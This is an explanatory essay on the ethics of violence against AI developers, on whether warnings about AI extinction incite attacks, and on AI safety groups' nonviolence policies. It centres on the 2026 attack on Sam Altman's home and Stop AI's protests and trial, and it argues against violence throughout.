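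Counting future generations does not solve this problem, because it increases the possible loss as much as the possible gain. If the stakes are a million times larger, an act that was harmful on average becomes a million times more harmful.

The stakes may also be smaller than longtermists assume. Suppose humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century. It would survive four more centuries on average, and removing all the risk from the present century would raise the average to five. The astronomical figures hold only if the risk is high now and later falls to almost nothing. Many people who fear AI expect this, because they think a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, but this is an extra assumption. Even without that assumption, 8 billion lives are at stake.

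*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on LessWrong, lists many ways attacks might raise the risk of extinction, including by ending cooperation between the United States and China. Readers objected that it ignored attacks on equipment and assumed that the public would blame the whole movement for a splinter group's acts. Whether violence works is an empirical question, but the arithmetic is a reason to refrain from it even if the evidence is mixed.

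However, the arithmetic cannot establish a rule against violence. For someone who is 51% sure that a killing would help, the result in the table is positive, even if the attack would also kill a hundred bystanders. Several writers who take such calculations seriously have therefore also argued for rules against acting on them.

### Rules against trusting one's own judgement

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument of this kind in two posts from October 2008. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he argued that people run on "corrupted hardware", because evolution shaped human brains so that people who seize power often sincerely believe they are doing it for everyone's benefit. The feeling that a terrible act would be righteous is therefore poor evidence that it is. He proposed following rules such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He still regarded this as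 consequentialism, because he defended the rules by the results of following them.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a rule could make sense. Suppose people consider murder for the greater good a million times, it would be for the best in 100 of those cases, and they judge correctly 99% of the time. They would recognise 99 of the 100 real cases, but they would also wrongly conclude that murder was justified in 9,999 of the others. Only about one in a hundred of the people who felt sure would be right, so each of them would do better to obey the rule than to act on that feeling.

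*Ethical Injunctions* added that some kinds of act occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons that nobody had considered. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that a clever person could account for bias and unexpected disasters in the calculation and then act on the result. He answered that people's reasoning about their own bias may also be biased, and that the moment of temptation is a bad time to decide whether one has outgrown a rule.

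A rule can also create benefits that exceptions would destroy. LessWrong's *Ethical Injunction* gives the example of a priest who hears a murderer's confession. Testifying might do some good, but if priests made exceptions for murder, murderers would not confess to them. Similarly, AI researchers can meet their critics and let protesters stand outside their offices because they trust these people not to attack. That trust would end if the rule against violence had an exception for critics who were frightened enough.

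Yudkowsky did not make his rules absolute. He discussed Knut Haukelid and other Norwegian saboteurs, who sank a ferry in 1944 to keep its cargo of heavy water from the German nuclear programme. They did not warn the watchman who had helped them. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thought that Germany very probably would not have built a bomb anyway, but he wrote that he "can't say a word against it". Anyone who sees an AI company as the equivalent of the Nazi programme could claim the same exception. The comparison is poor, because the saboteurs were acting for the Allies in a war against an occupying army, and Germany could not easily replace the cargo. But a rule that allows this exception relies on people to recognise a bad comparison when they are most afraid.

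Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, saw a similar weakness in effective altruism. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), he argued that maximizing one thing means sacrificing everything else to it, which is a terrible idea unless that thing is certainly the right one. Effective altruists try to maximize "good", which none of them can define or measure. One reply is that a competent maximizer would see the value of honesty and keeping promises. Karnofsky doubted that this would protect the movement, because even if 80% of its utilitarians agreed, the other 20% could ruin trust within it. He thought effective altruists mostly behaved well because they were moderate people with ordinary values, not because of their ideas. After a scandal two months later, he said he would write that part less reassuringly.

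William MacAskill and Toby Ord, philosophers who helped found effective altruism, also accept limits on what people may do for a good cause. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that people should respect constraints against harming others even when breaking them seems likely to produce a better outcome. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord warned that people who think the stakes are immense may feel entitled to do whatever it takes, and that one person who acts on that feeling could discredit the whole cause. Both have argued that people who are unsure which moral theory is true should give weight to more than one. On this view, even someone who leans towards consequentialism should take seriously the possibility that killing is wrong whatever its results.

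### The unilateralist's curse

A large group of people who fear AI can be dangerous when any member can act alone, even if each has good judgement. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that people who all want the common good will act too often if each relies only on their own judgement.

Suppose that 100 people each consider an attack that would do more harm than good, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. There is therefore about a 63% chance that at least one of them attacks, and with 1,000 people an attack is almost certain.

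Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compared this to an auction. The winning bidder has the highest estimate of what the item is worth, and so has probably overestimated it. Similarly, the first person to attack is probably the one who most overestimates the benefits of attacking.

The 63% figure holds only if people make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same arguments and were always right or wrong together, the chance of an attack would be only 1%, but when they were wrong, all 100 would be ready to carry it out. Real communities fall somewhere between these extremes.

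Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people give weight to what others in their position think before they act. A modest version would require each of the 100 people to get the agreement of a different, equally reliable and independent colleague. This would reduce the chance of an attack from 63% to about 1%.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that the three philosophers conceded that history does not clearly support their principle. Inventors and dissidents have often done much good by ignoring the majority. But when a dissident publishes an unpopular idea, other people can answer it and later reject it. Nobody can reverse a killing, and a person who plans one in secret cannot ask others to check the reasoning. In the case of AI, the protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI both already reject violence.

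The unilateralist's curse also applies to AI companies. If several of them could each build a dangerous system, the most optimistic one would decide for everybody. This is a good argument for laws that bind all of them, but it does not justify an attack, because the attacker would also be deciding for everybody.

### Is it defence of others?

Some people may defend an attack without adding up lives. Most people think a bystander may use force to stop a murderer, and someone who believes AI developers threaten everyone's lives could claim to be doing the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) discusses the usual conditions for such force, though not in connection with AI. The target must be liable to harm, the force must be necessary and proportionate, and it must normally have some prospect of success.

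**Liability** means that the target has no right, in the circumstances, against being harmed. On one account, only people who are to blame for a threat are liable. An AI researcher who sincerely believes that their work makes the world safer might not be to blame even if the work ended in disaster. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people can be liable without being to blame. For example, a careful driver whose car goes out of control is liable to defensive force because she knew that driving carries risks. This account supports an attacker's case the most, since the heads of leading AI companies have publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction.

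But McMahan's account also applies to attackers. In another of his examples, a homeowner mistakes an innocent visitor for an escaped murderer and aims a gun at him. Her mistake is reasonable, but she is still responsible for an unjust threat, and the visitor may defend himself. If AI was not going to kill everyone, a person who attacks an AI researcher is in the homeowner's position. No plausible account of liability covers everyone an attack might harm, because a researcher's family or a night guard threatens nobody. Prosecutors say the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home meant to kill anyone inside.

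It is harder to say whether a small contribution to a threat makes someone liable. In one thought experiment, a murderer holds his victim down in a bath while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres are enough to drown him. No single helper makes a difference, yet it seems that the victim may kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. An AI engineer might be like one of the helpers. In the example, however, killing a helper seems permissible only because it saves the victim.

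**Necessity** requires defenders to choose the least harmful adequate means they have. They may reject a gentler option that would almost certainly fail, and people who have lost hope in treaties and elections sometimes reason this way about AI. But they would have to show that violence is much more likely to succeed than the legal means still open to them. Campaigners who have lost a political argument can still lobby, sue, strike and protest, and New York has already paused construction of the largest data centres.

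**Proportionality** weighs the harm of an attack against the benefit that the attack itself would achieve. In theory, this is the easiest condition for an attacker to meet, because almost any harm would be small compared with 8 billion deaths. But if the attack would only delay one company by a few weeks, the attacker cannot count the survival of humanity as the benefit. Harming people who are not liable, such as guards and relatives, would require a much larger benefit.

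The argument for violence fails most clearly on **prospect of success**. Three days after the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argued that investors would replace any executive who tried to stop AI development, that other researchers would soon make the same discoveries, and that a ban would have to apply in every country to work. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would only make everyone die slightly later, not save 5% of humanity. He compared violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not work however desperate the parent is.

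A reader objected that nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas an attacker may believe that Altman is speeding up a dangerous race. The objection is fair, but it does not justify the attack. A delay prevents extinction only if people use the extra time to make AI safe or agree to stop building it, and a killing would not make them better able to do either.

Philosophers recognise cases in which futile resistance seems permissible. For example, a man surrounded by killers may shoot one even though he will certainly die, perhaps to defend his dignity. This is a much weaker justification for attacking AI staff, who are not physically attacking anyone and whose threat to humanity is uncertain. The law is stricter and generally requires the danger to be imminent.

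Yudkowsky himself proposes a treaty that governments would enforce, as a last resort, by destroying illegal data centres with conventional weapons. He distinguishes this from terrorism because states can announce the rules in advance, so anyone can avoid the force by obeying them. Another reader replied that states also use force unpredictably, and that Parliament had good grounds to fight Charles I in the English Civil War even though he was king. The Civil War example shows that unlawful force may sometimes be legitimate, but Parliament was a representative body claiming to defend known laws, whereas a lone attacker represents nobody and gives the target no rule to obey.

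Damaging property does not involve the right to life in the same way, and the climate writer Andreas Malm defends some sabotage as long as it does not harm people. A saboteur would still have to show that the damage was necessary and likely to work.

### Are rules based on consequences firm enough?

*From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, published on the website Garry's List, criticises Yudkowsky's answer to a journalist who asked why he did not attack data centres. Yudkowsky replied that an attack by him would not stop AI. The article objects that this answer "is not 'because violence is wrong'". On this reading, he would have no reason to hold back if he came to think that violence worked.

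That criticism is unfair to Yudkowsky, whose 2008 posts defended a rule against murder that applies even when murder seems to work. In his 2026 essay he also explained that some readers would not believe an appeal to his movement's good character, so he chose an argument that did not depend on it. But the criticism does identify a weakness in that argument, which on its own might not restrain somebody who disagrees with him about what an attack would achieve.

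Sam Bankman-Fried is the standard example in this dispute, although his crime was fraud. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's largest donors. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted him a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Critics think Bankman-Fried took the logic of expected value too seriously. In an interview that March, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried was willing to take the bet repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything is left by then is only about 0.1%.

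Defenders reply that effective altruists had long rejected such behaviour. Yudkowsky had even used robbing banks for the greater good as an example of reasoning that nobody should trust. Bankman-Fried's motives are unclear. He denied intending to defraud anyone, and he told a reporter after the collapse that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. If that was true, his case is weak evidence that moral arithmetic leads to crime, but if he believed he was helping the world, the published warnings did not stop him.

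The non-consequentialist answer is that killing wrongs the victim, who has a right not to die for other people's plans. The victim keeps this right even if someone estimates that the killing would do more good than harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, states the prohibition in the title of his post *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

An absolute rule would forbid killing one innocent person even if that were certain to save everybody else on Earth, and many philosophers who believe in rights cannot accept this. They allow a right to be overridden when the alternative is far worse, as when a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Preventing human extinction might seem to be the clearest possible exception.

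But these philosophers permit killing only when the good far outweighs the harm. The bystander in the trolley case can also see that diverting the trolley will save five people. An attacker who is 51% sure of helping, with a 49% chance of making extinction more likely, has odds closer to a coin toss. It is hard to see how such odds could override another person's right to life.

The two approaches therefore agree about attacks on AI staff, but a person who refrains from violence only because it would be counterproductive may reconsider after every political defeat, when hope in lawful methods is weakest. Believing that the victim has a right to live adds a reason to refrain that does not depend on the campaign's success.

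## Does alarming talk about AI make violence more likely?

Nobody has shown that warnings about human extinction make violence more likely, though several prominent people made that claim after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Research on political speech supports a narrower worry. Aggressive language can increase approval of violence among people who are already aggressive, and broadcasts that openly encouraged killing have led to more killing.

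### Stochastic terrorism and incitement

To accuse someone of stochastic terrorism is to say that their public speech makes violence by some unknown listener more likely, even though it doesn't order any. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Gordon Woo, who estimates the risk of disasters for insurers, used the phrase in 2002 when writing about the odds of terrorist attacks. The phrase gained its current meaning in January 2011, when an anonymous blogger on the political website Daily Kos accused hostile broadcasters of provoking attacks that were "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable".

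A gunman in Tucson, Arizona, had just shot Congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords and killed six people. Many commentators blamed a map on which Sarah Palin's political committee had marked Giffords's district with crosshairs. The shooting made the idea popular but is a poor example of it, because no evidence emerged that the gunman had seen the map, and doctors later diagnosed him with schizophrenia.

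American law on incitement is much narrower. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally about possible revenge against the government. Under the Court's test, the state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and the speech is likely to cause it. In 1973 the Court protected a demonstrator who had shouted about taking the street "later", because he had not called for anything immediate.

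A forecast that AI will kill everyone doesn't advocate a crime, so it is well outside this test. Even a violent remark about AI developers is usually lawful unless it is a genuine threat or urges people to act at once. American courts do not recognise stochastic terrorism as an offence, so accusing someone of it is a moral or causal claim.

Scholars disagree about whether the term "stochastic terrorism" is useful. The threat-assessment specialists Molly Amman and J. Reid Meloy use it to describe how a public figure's hostility can reach a lone attacker whom the figure has never met. Critics object that it has no settled definition. Some writers apply it only when the speaker wants violence, while others apply it whenever violence is foreseeable, which could cover almost any harsh criticism. An X user quoted by Mowshowitz called the term "unfalsifiable" and noted that the American left and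 right have each used it against the other.

Researchers could in principle test whether alarming talk about AI makes violence more likely, but they would need data on many attacks. Suppose that attacks happen independently and that alarming talk doubles their average rate from one a year to two. About 26% of years would have two or more attacks without the talk, and about 59% would with it, so researchers could not tell from one such year whether the talk had raised the rate. Fear of extinction appears to have motivated only one well-documented attack so far.

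### The Time article and the dispute over air strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's critics usually start with an article he wrote for Time in March 2023. In it, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems, enforced by international agreement. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs.

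The investor Garry Tan, writing on Garry's List, summarised this as a call for "airstrikes on data centers" and left out the treaty. Yudkowsky complained in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that other opponents had invented quotations in which he proposed bombing or "nuking" data centres. One reader of the essay responded by citing an unscripted remark in which Yudkowsky had imagined a treaty committing the United States and China to use nuclear weapons, and another cited his apology for it. His complaint is fair about the Time article, but the talk of nuclear weapons had some basis in his remark.

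He defended his plain wording by arguing that a treaty works only if states know in advance what will happen to those who break it. He said wars have started because a government misread a threat, and gave Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939 as a possible example.

After the attack, the podcast host Liron Shapira debated the article with John Alioto, an AI engineer. Alioto argued that the article's violent rhetoric had helped to create the situation. Shapira replied that he and others who feared extinction were not calling for lawless violence. *You can't trust violence*, a post on LessWrong, defends the article by arguing that few uses of state force could be more legitimate than preventing everyone's death.

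Other people have discussed attacks on data centres without being widely accused of inciting anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, a state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They suggested building data centres far from cities to protect civilians.

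Yudkowsky's treaty would stop everyone from building superintelligence, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to stop any one state from winning the race, using threats that would not require a treaty. Both proposals involve governments destroying computers in another country, and neither asks private citizens to do anything. A disturbed reader could still conclude from either one that data centres are legitimate targets. But the man accused of the April attack allegedly went to an executive's house and an office, which does not resemble Yudkowsky's proposal.

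Critics also blame *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published in September 2025. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. The suspect reportedly recommended the book on PauseAI's server.

### Who was blamed after the attack

Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, made the most direct accusation by an official. Two days after the attack, he wrote that "doomers" should "take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) quotes another post in which Krishnan called the attack "the logical outcome" of the book. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, was more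 careful, asking the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI without saying whose rhetoric she meant.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Lehane criticised doomers for their dark view of humanity but also mocked enthusiasts who promise everyone a beachside home. He thought AI companies should do more to explain how the technology would help people.

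The investor Marc Andreessen went furthest, holding people who preach an "apocalypse cult" morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, according to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026). The legal claim is almost certainly wrong under the Brandenburg test. In his own 2023 manifesto, Andreessen listed "enemies" of technology and described impeding AI as "a form of murder", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, although he specified that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people.

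Tan made the accusation at the greatest length, and also blamed donors, politicians and newspapers that had interviewed Yudkowsky. He attributed the shooting at an Indianapolis councillor's home to the same ideology, though no evidence connects that attacker with fear of extinction. He called the suspect a PauseAI member with six "community roles", but PauseAI says the suspect had no role. A role on Discord is a label on an account, and users can often choose their own, which may explain the contradiction.

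Nirit Weiss-Blatt was making a similar argument before the attack on Altman's home. Her Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, written after the OpenAI lockdown of November 2025, collected statements by Stop AI's founders. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, had written in 2024 that if AI developers were treated as the danger required, "many would have a bullet put through their head". After the attack, Weiss-Blatt read the suspect's Discord posts and saw "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk. The posts don't establish whether he developed his fears on Discord or already had them when he joined.

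Some criticism came from people who work on AI safety or know the field well. According to The AI Daily Brief, the policy writer Dean Ball thought that some campaigners' condemnations of violence sounded like the disclaimer "this is not financial advice". The safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that activism by non-experts now adds little, because experts already discuss the risks, and that it may do a lot of harm if it leads to violence.

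Altman withdrew the word "incendiary", which he had used to describe the New Yorker's profile of him, but not his wider point about the power of words. None of the other accusers, including Krishnan, Andreessen, Tan and Lehane, is known to have retracted anything.

### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that a warning does not become false because someone might misuse it. This is correct, since a reader's violence does not change how a superintelligence would behave or whether it would kill everyone. But his answer addresses only the people who treat the attack as evidence against his forecast. A true statement can still be dangerous to make. For example, a newspaper that prints a threatened person's address may help an attacker find them.

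His stronger reply is that if the danger is real, people need to hear about it in order to prevent it, and that a rule against frightening an unstable listener would forbid most serious warnings about anything. He wrote that public speech should not be "held hostage to the whim of any madman". Soares rejected the idea that belief in extinction leads logically to violence, writing that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones" in a post quoted by Mowshowitz.

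Others pointed out that the heads of AI companies had spread the same fear. In 2014 Elon Musk said that AI developers were "summoning the demon". Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Platformer recalled. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* noted that executives who had once told Congress that AI was frightening were now telling everybody to calm down. This makes the accusation look selective. It would also be hard to trace one person's fear to campaigners when the target of the attack had expressed it too, though none of this shows that such talk is harmless.

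Robert Wright, a journalist, proposed another possible cause, the belief that rich people are blocking regulation, and saw no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight. His example was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $50 million to a political fund that opposes candidates who support AI rules. Wright more or less admitted that he was speculating, and the public parts of the suspect's document do not mention political donations. PauseAI similarly warned that people without peaceful ways to act on their concerns may act alone, according to The Decoder. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Both groups have an interest in this conclusion because it makes their own work part of the solution.

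Another reply is that people who do not fear AI can also encourage violence when they taunt those who do. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz collected posts of this kind. One asked Holly Elmore of PauseAI US why she did not "go bomb a data center" if stopping AI was so important. The writer probably meant to expose an inconsistency. But anyone who believes in stochastic terrorism should worry more about this post than about a forecast of AI's dangers, because the post names a violent act and urges the listener to carry it out.

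Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he conceded that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action.

### What research on speech has found

No published experiment appears to have tested whether warnings that AI could cause human extinction change people's attitudes to violence. The closest studies concern political language, and most measure opinions rather than violence because researchers cannot ethically try to cause attacks.

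In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe ran two experiments in which participants saw political messages with either mild violent metaphors, such as "fight", or neutral words. He then asked them about political violence, including whether "a few well-aimed bullets" could fix some of the problems citizens have with the government. The metaphors made little difference overall, but they increased support for violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. This fits the idea that a message can be harmless to most listeners and still affect a few, though saying yes to a survey question is very far from attacking someone.

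Such questions also exaggerate support for violence, as Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 with four survey experiments on 4,904 people. Earlier surveys had suggested that 8% to 40% of Americans supported political violence. After the researchers accounted for inattentive answers and vague questions, their estimates were about a sixth of the typical earlier figure.

People's support for violence also depends partly on what they believe about the other side. In studies of 4,741 Americans published in 2022, Joseph Mernyk and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans each overestimated the other party's support for violence by 245% to 442%. Telling people the true figures reduced their own support for violence by 34%. This suggests that claims that "doomers" are secretly violent, or that AI companies want everybody dead, could make violence more acceptable to people who believe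 them.

Two studies measured violence rather than opinions. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany with anti-refugee posts on a far-right party's Facebook page. When such posts were frequent, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. This pattern disappeared during internet and Facebook outages, which makes it more likely that the posts themselves had an effect. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages with and without reception of a radio station that encouraged the killing of Tutsi during the 1994 genocide. He attributed about 10% of the violence to its broadcasts.

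These results show that speech can cause violence, but the speech involved was very different from predictions about machines. The Rwandan station supported a massacre the authorities had already organised, and the German posts stirred up hostility to an ethnic minority.

### Separating warnings from accusations and calls to act

People in this dispute use "rhetoric" for several kinds of speech that probably carry different risks.

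| Kind of speech | Example | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a danger | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | No direct test |
| Accusing named people of a terrible crime | Stop AI's claim that OpenAI was attempting the "murder of everyone" | Indirect: people accept harm to those they think deserve it |
| Dehumanising language | Calling AI developers vermin (invented example) | Mixed: depends on the motive for harm |
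| Call to act | Telling people to burn down laboratories | Strongest, though from a genocide |

Dehumanising language may do less to encourage this kind of violence than is often assumed. In five studies published in 2017, Tage Rai and colleagues found that dehumanising descriptions made participants more willing to harm strangers for money, but not more willing to harm people for acting immorally. People who punish wrongdoers usually want them to understand the punishment, which means seeing them as human. An attacker who thinks an AI executive is a mass murderer has a moral motive, so accusing executives of murder may be more dangerous than dehumanising them.

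Mowshowitz draws roughly the same line. He asks people worried about AI to stop calling developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they think it is accurate, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He defends conditional statements about what AI would do, including the book's title, because they describe cause and effect without assigning blame. But listeners can supply the blame themselves. Someone who believes that superintelligence will kill everyone, and knows that a certain company is trying to build it, could easily conclude that its developers are murderers.

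Certainty may make that step easier, as Ball has argued. Someone who hears that extinction is 10% likely has an obvious reason to doubt that a desperate act is needed, while someone who hears that "everyone dies" does not. But Yudkowsky sincerely thinks that extinction is very likely, so he would mislead people if he quoted a lower number to calm them.

Explicit calls to act are the easiest to judge. Tan quotes an unnamed spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety as saying that people should "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down". He gives no date or context, which could matter a great deal, but people can warn the public about AI without saying such a thing.

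### What speakers can reasonably be asked to do

Speakers can avoid most of the risky language without hiding what they believe. They can say how dangerous they think AI is and how unsure they are, criticise decisions without calling people murderers, and avoid publishing home addresses. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* similarly asks company leaders to be open about the risks of AI without doomerism.

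People who warn about AI can speak against violence before anyone commits it. In *Radical American Partisanship* (2022), Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason reported that short messages against violence from Joe Biden or Donald Trump reduced some partisans' approval of it. A frightened listener is more likely to trust Yudkowsky or Soares on this subject than to trust OpenAI. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders of his movement have some responsibility to ask followers to behave, but says that no movement can succeed every time because some listeners will be mentally ill, which seems a fair limit. People who mock believers for not being violent have the same responsibility.

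Some accusers wanted people to stop claiming that AI could end humanity, however carefully they worded it. Shoshana Weissmann, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that people "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to the violence and that "it has to stop". RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) made the milder request that people tone down apocalyptic language while still discussing real concerns about safety.

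The demand for silence is more worrying when it comes from someone with power, and Krishnan was writing as a government adviser. He had helped to draft an executive order against state AI laws, according to the Revolving Door Project, which monitors officials' ties to business. That gave him a political reason to discredit people who wanted such laws. Neither his interest nor the campaigners' interest in denying any link with the attack settles who is right. But officials who treat a forecast as incitement could discourage researchers and employees from reporting dangers the public needs to know about. People who think the forecast is mistaken can explain why, which might also reassure someone frightened by it.

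## What have AI safety groups done to prevent violence?

The main protest groups had rules against violence well before the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. They have warned people who brought up violence, and Stop AI reported one of its founders to the police. It is hard to show that these steps have prevented an attack.

### The written rules

PauseAI asks everyone at its protests to follow an eight-point code. Protesters promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, to obey the law, and to report threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police. Under the last point, "action over doom", they promise to focus on solutions. The code is undated, but an early version of PauseAI's protest page already mentioned a code of conduct. The list of past protests in that version ends in February 2024.

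A second code covers PauseAI's events and online forums. It bans threats, including threats made by sharing someone's private information. Penalties range from an informal talk to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities. A March 2026 copy of PauseAI's list of web pages includes this code, so some version of it existed before the attack.

PauseAI US has its own organising channels. Holly Elmore told Goldman that the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages to avoid being associated with extreme views. These measures are partly meant to protect its reputation, but vetting can also keep out dangerous people.

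Stop AI allows its members to break the law but not to hurt anyone. It calls itself "a non-violent civil resistance organization" in a written proposal, and *You can't trust violence* says the group had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start.

Discussion forums need different rules, because their users argue about ethics and often use violent examples. In December 2012 Eliezer Yudkowsky announced a LessWrong policy that let moderators delete posts advocating or asking about violence against identifiable real people. The policy exempted thought experiments about imaginary people, such as trolley problems. The Effective Altruism Forum, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, has told users that moderators may remove material advocating serious harm or crime.

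A code of conduct for protesters is less relevant to organisations that mainly publish or lobby. MIRI publishes research and arguments, and its leaders, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, have argued against violence under their own names. ControlAI mainly educates lawmakers and their staff, according to Democracy Now!

### Moderating a public forum

Anyone can join PauseAI's Discord server, in keeping with the group's stated wish to welcome new people and ideas. But PauseAI tells people to sign a volunteer agreement before they take on work for the group.

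Under PauseAI's safeguarding protocol, moderators watch the server day to day and pass serious matters to a designated safeguarding contact. The contact assesses the immediate risk, decides whether to call the police, chooses a penalty and keeps a confidential record. The contact can also suspend someone while looking into a complaint, and can share information without the consent of the person who reported it if there is a risk of serious harm. In an emergency, members should call the emergency services first.

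The protocol is mainly meant to protect participants, especially children, from harassment and abuse. Its warning signs include distress, isolation and sudden changes in behaviour, which someone planning an attack might also show. But it gives no specific advice about a member who talks of harming an outsider. Organisers and chapter leaders must familiarise themselves with the protocol, and it describes no further training.

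Moderators may see little evidence that a member is dangerous. Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of attacking Altman's home, posted on PauseAI's server about once every three weeks on average. Both groups whose forums he used enforced their rules against violent talk, but he allegedly attacked anyway. Neither group has said that it reported him to the police beforehand, and the messages made public so far would have given the police little to act on.

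Banning people for violent talk helps keep other readers from mistaking it for the group's view, but it also ends the moderators' contact with the person they are worried about. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) warns of desperate people acting alone with nobody urging restraint, and a ban could put someone in that position. A private conversation before the ban might help, and PauseAI's rules allow for one. However, volunteers with no clinical training may not be able to help someone who is seriously ill.

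### Stop AI's blockades and the trial

From October 2024 to February 2025, members of Stop AI repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices. On 22 February, Guido Reichstadter locked the front doors with a steel chain, and he and others sat down in front of them. Sam Kirchner, who co-founded the group with Reichstadter, used a megaphone to invite bystanders to join "this act of civil disobedience". The offices were closed that day, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

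OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. All three admitted obstructing the company. They told KQED they wanted a trial to publicise their cause, and Stop AI said it would be the first time a jury had been asked about the threat of extinction from AI.

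Only Kaufmyn has stood trial so far. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The defendant must generally show that the danger was imminent and that no lawful alternative was adequate, which is difficult for protesters who could have demonstrated lawfully on the pavement. The defence also wanted Altman to testify, but a court quashed its subpoena in December 2025. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her.

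The jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end" (San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*). Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of concerns about free speech, Kaufmyn's lawyer told Gazetteer SF.

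Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven because each day served counted as two. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she could settle her fines with 128 hours of community service and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She was 69 when she began her sentence on 14 August 2026.

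International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described Kaufmyn as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had already spent time in jail in December 2025, but he was awaiting trial, so Kaufmyn is probably the first to serve a sentence. There appears to be no public report of a verdict on Reichstadter. A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner in November 2025 after he missed a hearing.

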